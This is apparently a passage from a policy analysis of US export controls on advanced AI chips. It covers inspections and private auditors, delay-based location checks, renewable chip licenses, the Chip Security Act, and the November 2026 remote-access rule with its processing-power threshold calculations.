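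The two-day deadline is the important part because an operator that had sold thousands of chips would have great difficulty getting 50 of them back in time if asked for them all at once. An operator that had diverted only a handful might conceivably recover one.

Operators would object to pulling working chips out of servers. Avellar and Grunewald reply that operators already remove chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

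The claim that returns would add only a small fraction to existing swaps holds better for a whole country than for a single site. The 59 returns needed to detect a 5% gap at that site would more than double its replacements, and the 299 needed for a 1% gap would be more than six times the normal number. Across a country with 500,000 chips, operators would already be replacing about 2,250 a year, so 299 returns would add only 13%. Return requests therefore suit a check on a whole country's chips better than a thorough audit of one operator. The study also covered older chips, and removing a chip from a densely packed, liquid-cooled Blackwell rack may be more disruptive.

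BIS could lend operators spare chips while theirs are away for inspection. The US offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The larger obstacle is that the registry does not exist. It would have to track chips through every resale, and BIS would need help from foreign resellers and governments.

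Cameras also need to be part of a wider inspection system, because they only cover sites that inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s partly because it concentrated on inspecting declared facilities. BIS could make the same mistake if it carefully checked 10,000 declared chips while another 3,000 sat in an undeclared building.

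### Staff and money

BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, according to *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne. BIS has not published the share that involves AI chips, and Grunewald thinks it makes "very few" routine checks on them. At the time of the proposal, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

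In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or roughly one in 10,000. This ratio understates how well BIS covers risky exports, because most exports are harmless and BIS aims its checks at the risky ones. The absolute number of checks is a better guide. If all 55 operating data centers in Malaysia held controlled chips and BIS visited each one every three months, it would make 220 checks a year, about a seventh of its current worldwide total.

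The number of officers is growing. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). Its head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for 65. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

For fiscal year 2027, BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions in total, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The legal news site Mondaq puts its 2026 budget at $235 million. Most of the increase would go to enforcement:

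| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress decides whether BIS gets the money. It had already raised the enforcement budget from $87 million in 2025, but David Peters (2026), who runs the unit, still described its resources as "spread thin" in February 2026. At the current ratio of 1,500 checks to 25 officials abroad, 65 officials might manage about 3,900. But officers also have other duties, and a proper inspection of a data center takes longer than a visit to a small importer. The new staff would also have to cover machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals as well as chips.

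### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private companies to do most of the inspecting. An importer of AI chips would have to hire one of them, either as a condition of its license or in exchange for an exemption from the license requirement. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize a company that failed to carry it out. Candidates include the large accounting firms, and testing and certification companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, which already have inspectors in many countries.

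By the proposal's estimate, about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number BIS now does for all products. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 full-time staff to supervise the program, which it could plausibly find even without the 2027 budget.

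Inspections are estimated to cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which might cover a short visit by a local company but probably not flights, opening servers and cryptographic tests as well. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price.

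Private auditors could also get into data centers more easily. They would enter under a contract with the operator, so the host government would not have to admit foreign officials. But they couldn't compel anyone to answer questions. An operator could also end the contract, so BIS would have to require operators to report and explain any change of auditor.

The serious weakness is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. An auditor that reports violations may lose that client and frighten off others, so competition, which Grunewald counts on to improve methods, could also reward lax inspections. At the estimated price, the operator of a site with 10,000 chips would pay about $25,000 a year. The chips would be worth around $500 million, so an operator planning to divert them could afford to offer its auditor many times the normal fee.

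The threat of a BIS penalty helps deter auditors from skipping visits, but it does less to stop them from making every visit in their approved plan and accepting whatever the operator provides. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that export audits are only as reliable as the information they use, and that an end-use certificate is basically the buyer's own word. The proposal would also let manufacturers act as auditors, which creates a conflict of interest because they want to keep selling to the companies they inspect.

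BIS could reduce these problems by choosing the auditor itself and having importers pay into a common fund, so that no operator could reward a lenient auditor. It could also rotate auditors and send its own officers to re-inspect a few randomly chosen sites soon after each audit. If the officers found replicas that an auditor had passed as genuine, BIS could withdraw the auditing company's accreditation everywhere. A large certification company would lose much more from that than from one dissatisfied customer.

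## Checking location and disabling chips remotely

A remote location check could cover every connected chip in a data center every day, while inspectors might visit a few times a year. The check uses attestation, the same cryptographic proof of identity that inspectors can ask for on site, and measures how long the proof takes to arrive.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose an operator has declared a chip at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark because its location is known, checks the chip in four steps:

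1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the declared chip.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new, and a nearby computer can't reply on the chip's behalf without the key. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It has to travel both ways, so

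greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 km between the chip and the landmark. A chip that replies in 2 ms is therefore within about 200 km. Hong Kong is more than 2,500 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take roughly 25 ms even over a perfectly straight cable.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip 30 km away could in theory reply in 0.3 ms but might take 2 ms. These delays make the estimate less precise, but they don't make a distant chip look close.

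*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because whoever controls the connection can add delay. A chip that takes 40 ms to reply could be in Hong Kong, or in Johor on a bad connection. BIS would therefore have to require a fast reply from the declared site and treat a slow one as a failed check.

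A 200 km circle around Singapore includes Johor in Malaysia, the Indonesian island of Batam, and all of Singapore. An operator could move a chip from Johor to Singapore, which would be a reexport, and still pass the location check. The check is much better at ruling out China than at distinguishing between neighboring countries.

Measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an approach that uses each landmark's past delays to calculate the chip's most likely location. This gives a tighter estimate than the physical limit alone, but an unusually fast connection can make it inaccurate.

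Precision also depends on how close the landmarks are. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the method located a Blackwell B200 to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, but it located an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, only to within 298 km. A landmark on the same campus could place a chip within 10 km if the reply arrived within 0.1 ms.

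Operators may not want a foreign government to track their hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the chip could contact the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and work out its own position. It could then issue a signed statement that it is "in an allowable area" without revealing where. This requires more trust in the chip, because the chip makes the measurement instead of the landmark.

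### Silent chips and hidden users

A remote check can cover every chip rather than a sample. A landmark server could challenge all 10,000 chips at a large site overnight and list those that failed to reply.

But chips can reply only when they have power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method would miss diversion during shipping and warehousing. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked servers for China, and location checks could not have detected them in transit.

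BIS could partly make up for this by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. If the exporter registered a chip for a site in Johor and the chip had not replied from there within 60 days, BIS would know to ask about it. The chip might be in China by then, but BIS would find out much sooner than from an inspection the following year.

A chip that stops replying to location checks may be broken, switched off, cut off from the network or smuggled into China. A site with 10,000 chips might replace nearly one a week because of ordinary failures, so an occasional missing reply is normal. A power cut could stop a whole hall of chips from replying, but they would reply again once the power returned. If 400 chips stopped replying in the same week and didn't resume, BIS would have good reason to send inspectors.

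Some secure data centers have no internet connection, so they would need on-site audits or a landmark inside the facility that outsiders had reason to trust.

A location check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. The landmark times its own connection to the chip, so the reply from Johor still takes 2 ms even if the customer is in Shenzhen. The check by itself would therefore not help enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

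### Weaknesses and safeguards

The result is only as reliable as the chip's key, the network connection and the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary could manipulate delays or take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also make another device reply in the chip's place.

One proposal combines a central registry that ties each chip to a specific location with dense networks of landmarks near countries where diversion is likely. The registry makes deception harder because a diverted chip has to appear to be at its registered site, not just somewhere outside China. With several landmarks under separate control, BIS could also compare their results and notice if one differed from the others.

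Better protection for the key would have to come from the chip's design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that physical barriers to extracting the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing hardware.

For chips without a usable attestation key, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes a fingerprint based on physical differences between chips. The paper describes the guarantees as weaker than those of key-based attestation and the method as suited to cooperative data centers. The method might help an honest cloud company document its fleet, but it is a poor basis for catching a determined smuggler.

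Despite these weaknesses, delay-based checks are the only location checks that Avellar and Grunewald rate as both highly effective and not invasive. They expect that any single method could be evaded. They suggest checking location continuously and following up with video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

### Cost and readiness

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, that comes to $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The low end matches the estimated cost of private inspections for the same number of chips, but the network could check all of them far more often. These figures leave out the cost of staff to investigate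 failed checks.

Engineers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet's task is easier because it owns the chips and runs the data centers, so the people handling the chips have no reason to deceive it.

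Estimates differ on how long a wider system would take. Avellar and Grunewald list it among methods that could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates two to four years. The longer estimate comes from work on international agreements, where a rival state might try much harder than an ordinary smuggler to defeat the system.

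Nvidia's position has changed. When Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, proposed chip tracking in 2025, Nvidia said it could not track its products after sale, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. Foster told Reuters the technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. It can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips.

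In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The prototype and Nvidia's development work are better evidence than Foster's account that the method is feasible.

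On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track chips for US government audits.

This goes much further than an optional tool, since a company planning to divert its chips is unlikely to volunteer to be tracked. But a telecom company or a broker posing as an ordinary business might not count as a neocloud. Nvidia would also be collecting evidence against its own customers, which gives it a reason to interpret gaps generously. BIS could reduce this problem by receiving the measurements directly or running some of the landmarks itself.

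### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks mandatory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster was an original cosponsor. Huizenga also drafted the measure as an amendment to that year's defense bill. Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group.

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, as Ripon Advance reports in *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The approved text would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

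The Act does not require signal-delay checks, although its supporters often describe it as a location-tracking bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would also qualify, and that the Commerce Department chooses among the options. The department could therefore comply by requiring audits similar to those it already asks of approved data centers. This flexibility helps sites without an internet connection, but it also allows the department to write a weak rule.

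The Act also requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This suits one-sided evidence well, because a missing or slow reply would have to be reported even if nobody could prove that the chip was in China. Signs of tampering would also have to be reported.

Rehman, who has no legal training, compares the deadlines in the two versions:

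| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of failures and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if found appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

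If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not need basic mechanisms until December 2027, and the Commerce Department could wait until December 2030 to require stronger ones. Rehman considers this far too slow. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. However, the deadlines are upper limits and do not prevent the department from acting sooner or requiring surprise visits.

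The Act would largely not cover chips already in data centers, because its main duty applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. An operator in Johor could keep running its existing chips without a new mechanism, though it might need one to sell them.

The Act is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve attaching the Chip Security Act and two other bills. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not passed this one, and the final text was still to come.

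On the day of Scott's endorsement, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China. He had earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. His admission weakens the argument that tracking addresses a problem that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show which kind of tracking would work best.

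### Chips that need renewed permission

Foster originally planned to track chips and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

The simplest form of remote disabling is a stop command, but an operator could block one by unplugging the network cable. A license that expires avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it receives something. It could work like this:

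1. The manufacturer builds a secure processor into the chip and gives it the public key of a license issuer, such as BIS or a company acting for it.
2. The issuer sends a signed license that names the chip and says how long or how much it may compute.
3. The secure processor checks the signature and tracks how much of the allowance remains.
4. Before the license runs out, the chip requests another one. The issuer can require a successful location check or an up-to-date inspection before granting it.
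5. If no new license arrives, the secure processor slows the chip down or stops it.

This digital license is different from an export license, though the government could link the two. Slowing a chip is less drastic than stopping it. A chip running at 10% of its normal speed might still keep a small service running but would be nearly useless for training a large model.

The length of the license involves a trade-off. Suppose each chip asks for a new license when half of its current one remains. If the issuer refuses all renewals, or if its servers fail, the chips run out of permission at the same rate:

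| Length of license | When chips stop after the last renewal is refused | Longest outage that honest operators can safely survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 45 to 90 days | 45 days |
| 1 year | 6 to 12 months | 6 months |

A short license cuts off a diverted chip quickly but makes legitimate customers more dependent on the issuer. With a one-year license, a faulty renewal server would cause little disruption, but a hostile operator could use the chips for months after the United States withdrew permission.

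No AI chip on the market is publicly known to enforce licenses of this kind against a determined owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design, FlexHEG, in which a secure processor could enforce such rules. Location checks need only reliable proof of a chip's identity, but enforceable licenses also need hardware that can limit what the chip does and resist the owner's attempts to remove the limit. Foster acknowledged that blocking chips remotely would be technically challenging.

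### Why installed chips are hard to convert

Nvidia could add location checks to some existing chips through a firmware update, because those chips already contain a cryptographic key. It could also write an update that makes the chips require a renewed license to keep working, but the operator would have to install it, and an operator that expected to be cut off would refuse.

If an operator refuses a location update, its chips fail to reply and BIS knows that something is wrong, but if it refuses a licensing update, the chips keep running. BIS could make future sales conditional on installing the update, though this would sway only operators that wanted more chips.

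After installing the update, the operator might try to go back to older firmware that doesn't require a license. Some chips, including the H100, appear to have protection against this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the current protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

The chip also has to keep count of its remaining allowance where the owner can't reset it. The owner must not be able to bypass the secure processor and use the computing parts directly. These properties depend on circuits and physical protection, which a manufacturer can't add over the internet.

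A mandatory scheme would therefore begin with new chips and reach most of the world's computing power only as operators replaced their old ones. Until then, operators in third countries could keep running hundreds of thousands of chips without the controls. These older chips might even become more valuable to barred customers because they would keep working without a license renewal.

### The dispute over remote disabling

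The main argument for renewable licenses is that they would still work if inspectors could no longer enter the data center, for example after a political break with the host government. Supporters see them as the only control over the hardware itself that would still work in that case. Unlike a fine or a refused sale, a lapsed license would stop chips that an operator already has, without help from the local police.

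*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that strong FlexHEG devices would make location checks unnecessary, since governments could rely on remote rules instead. That depends heavily on how well the devices resist attack, because an operator or state that holds the chips can spend months attacking them in a laboratory. Defeating 10,000 chips would be slow and expensive if each had to be opened separately, but if one attack revealed a flaw that could be exploited through software on all of them, the control would be lost almost at once.

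Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets an outsider turn it off. Nvidia's objection is much weaker against location checks than against renewable licenses. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location, but the landmark cannot use this to read the customer's data or stop the chip.

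A renewable license, on the other hand, is a kind of kill switch, because the issuer can disable a chip by letting its license expire. This is true even if the manufacturer describes the license openly or calls it a safeguard.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But by the Fund's own description, the text only bars reading the Act as requiring them, which could still allow a manufacturer to build a kill switch. On either reading, the Act is a poor legal basis for compulsory renewable licenses, so Foster would need his separate bill.

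Renewable licenses would create a security risk by making many data centers depend on one issuer. An attacker who kept the issuer offline for 15 days could begin to shut down every chip on a 30-day license. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could renew licenses for diverted chips indefinitely. Longer licenses and backup issuers would reduce the danger of an outage, but longer licenses would also delay a legitimate cutoff, and each backup issuer would give thieves another target.

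Host governments have reason to worry even if nobody hacks the system. If Malaysian banks and hospitals relied on these chips, the United States could disrupt their services during a trade dispute unrelated to diversion. A promise to cut off only violators would offer limited reassurance, because the United States would decide who they were. Slowing the chips instead of disabling them, and giving public notice first, would limit the damage, though notice would also give a violator more time to use the chips.

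China has objected both to possible backdoors and to the wider controls. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later, its embassy in Washington criticized plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. China's warning about remote disabling may still be right, even though China has an obvious interest in defeating the controls. Chinese chip makers could repeat the warning to buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf.

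American companies could lose sales if those buyers believed it. ActuIA notes that Foster's plan would also make chips more complex to design for AMD, Intel and start-ups as well as Nvidia. Industry lobbyists, who have money at stake, say even the Chip Security Act's requirements would constrain the American chip business. Six companies that track sensitive shipments also have money at stake, and they argue that the Act would make the business more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

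The effect of these controls on sales probably depends on what buyers get in return. A Malaysian operator might accept daily location checks if they meant faster export approval, since the checks are a small burden and cannot interrupt its business. It would want much more in return for accepting a chip that the US government could disable remotely, especially if a rival supplier had a good enough alternative.

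Sharing control of license renewals could make the chips easier to sell, but it would be hard to do without weakening US control. If the Malaysian government could renew licenses on its own, Malaysian customers would have less to fear from the US government. But the United States could then no longer stop the chips from working if Malaysia's government turned against it, which is when supporters most want it to have that power.

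## Checking who uses the computing power

An operator can pass every inspection and location check while renting its chips to a company that could not get a license to buy them. The chips stay in their approved racks, and the customer sends them work over the network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this remote access a "path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports. Chinese companies have used it for years. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese AI company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties.

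### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

Renting computing power was generally legal because BIS treated it as a service. In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS replied in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter if a customer sent its results abroad.

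Under the opinion, sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be an export. Americans also needed a license for any service that they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. If BIS had licensed a computer on condition that certain nationals could not use it, the condition still applied when the owner rented it out. BIS exempted clouds from this condition if they spread work across so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

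The second opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. BIS applied the same reasoning and found that this was not an export of software, since the foreign user only sends data to a server and gets processed data back. Both opinions predate the chip controls by years, so BIS had not considered a customer that rents thousands of chips it is barred from buying.

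In May 2025, BIS warned that Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a license if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company based in an embargoed country. The warning did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model.

### Suitcases of data in Malaysia

A month later, Huang and Lin (2025) described one such rental in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. In early March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including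 model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The developer had used the same data center in 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

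Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying whether anyone had broken local law, but Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions". The ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal, but it was unclear whether renting the chips counted as circumvention.

### Section 744.24

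Congress has tried to close this gap with a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told companies in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* to expect to verify customers and document transactions more thoroughly. The bill was still before Congress when BIS issued its own rule in November.

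BIS instead regulates the export, reexport or transfer of the chips, under its new section 744.24 of the EAR, and makes the license depend on who will use them. This way, it doesn't have to call a rental an export. The section therefore covers foreign data centers but not a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since nobody exported those chips.

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum across chips. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and BIS decides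 applications case by case.

A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore counts as a Chinese customer. The Kuala Lumpur company with the offshore parent would too, if its ownership traces back to China. A start-up with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore probably would not count, even if a Chinese investor holds 20% of it. But BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, so they should at least find out about the 20% stake.

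The license requirement covers the whole data center. Suppose a data center exceeds the threshold by renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, and orders 500 more chips for a Malaysian bank. The supplier needs a license for the bank's chips too. This gives operators a reason to keep Chinese customers at a separate site, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider doing this.

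Using separate buildings may not be enough, though, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator runs sites in Johor and Jakarta as one cloud and rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s at each, it has to count all 1,000 together. If the sites run independently, the operator may be able to count them separately. The definition is less clear about a customer that rents from two unconnected operators and links the chips itself.

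It is also unclear whether the operator must count its Chinese customers' computing power together. In describing the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would be well below the limit individually but above it combined. Until BIS clarifies this, the safe course is to count them together. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

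If an operator bought its chips to serve Malaysian customers and later begins providing Chinese customers with computing power above the threshold, it needs a license for that change, even if it had no part in the original export. The rules also cover foreign-built servers with only a small share of American parts, because BIS removed the usual exemption for low US content.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or posts for a social media feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

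Data centers that were already above the threshold before November 19, 2026, have 90 days (until about February 17, 2027) to get a license if they want to continue.

### Working out the threshold

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia often advertises speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but the EAR counts only the speed without it.

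Nvidia's specifications for the usual server version of the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so about 989 trillion without. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives 15,824 TPP per chip. A customer exceeds the threshold with 759 of these chips, which total 12,010,416 TPP, but not with 758, which total 11,994,592.

Whether that last chip is needed to exceed the threshold depends on rounding. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, which gives each H100 15,832 TPP, so the 758th chip already puts the total over the threshold. An operator should leave a margin of at least a few chips and ask Nvidia for the official figure.

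The same calculation for two newer chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation gives much smaller numbers:

| Chip | Speed without sparsity (trillions per second) | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Aggregate TPP at that number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, rounded down | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 758 | 11,994,592 |
| H100, exact half | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 |
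| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 |
| GB300, per GPU | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 | 12,000,000 |

Two hundred GB300 GPUs total exactly 12,000,000 TPP, which is allowed because the rule applies only above that number. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a Chinese developer renting two racks would have 8,640,000 TPP, and renting a third would raise the total to 12,960,000, above the threshold.

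The GB300's figure depends on its speed at 4 bits, a very coarse format more useful for running models than for training them. At 16 bits, 200 GB300s are about a third slower than 758 H100s, so the rule is somewhat stricter for developers who train models on the newer chips.

If the 300 servers in the Malaysian case each held eight H100s, the developer had 2,400 chips and about 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold. The Wall Street Journal did not name the chip, but almost any recent Nvidia server chip would put the total above the threshold.

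A customer just below the threshold could still train a large model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its December 2024 model, in 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. The same number of chip-hours would take about 153 days on 758 H100s. The threshold would slow a developer of that size but not stop it. It would be a much greater obstacle to training today's largest models.

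### What an operator has to check

In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that they did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Now an operator that wants to stay below the threshold has to know where its customers' ultimate parent companies are based.

Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the November rule, describe checks that exporters could make on high-risk buyers. A cloud operator could use them too. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur asks to rent 1,000 H100s. The operator would collect:

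- its legal name, registration number and address
- its owners, subsidiaries and parent companies, with the size of each shareholding
- the names of its directors, top executives and large shareholders
- what it intends to use the chips for

The operator would then compare the names with the Entity List and other US lists of restricted parties. Several companies sell software that does this and also searches corporate records for hidden links. But finding no match isn't enough under section 744.24, because a company can be based in China without being on any list. The operator also has to trace the chain of ownership to the top. If it ends at an offshore holding company whose owners are secret, the operator should refuse to provide that much computing power until it learns who they are.

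A customer may also be a reseller. If the operator rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore cloud company, and that company rents 900 of them to a developer in Shenzhen, the operator's records list only the Singapore company. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs a contract that requires the reseller to disclose its large customers and keep auditable records.

The next check compares the declared use with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power. The operator could read the annual accounts and registry filings of the company in Kuala Lumpur. A two-month-old company with no revenue and no engineers would have trouble explaining why it needs $25 million of chips. A front company with a plausible business could explain it easily, so Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low.

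The exception for recommender systems makes this check more important and harder. A large Chinese retailer needs chips to recommend products but may also be developing a language model, so the operator can't tell from its line of business how it will use the chips. The operator could ask the retailer to name the systems it will run and the staff in charge, and to estimate the computing power each system needs. An estimate far above what comparable retailers use would be a reason to ask more questions, but the retailer could still switch to another kind of model after approval.

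An outside auditor can test how well the operator makes these checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS collect the auditors' reports on an online platform, which would compare the list of customers above a certain size with the ownership reports received. This comparison would reveal a missing report but not a customer that the operator had left off the list, so the auditor also needs an independent measure of how much computing power each customer received.

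### Auditing capacity

For this, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing power that a cloud provider makes available to each customer. The provider would gather the logs that assign chips to customers, its bills and, where possible, data on power use. It would then estimate the total work done for each customer with this formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

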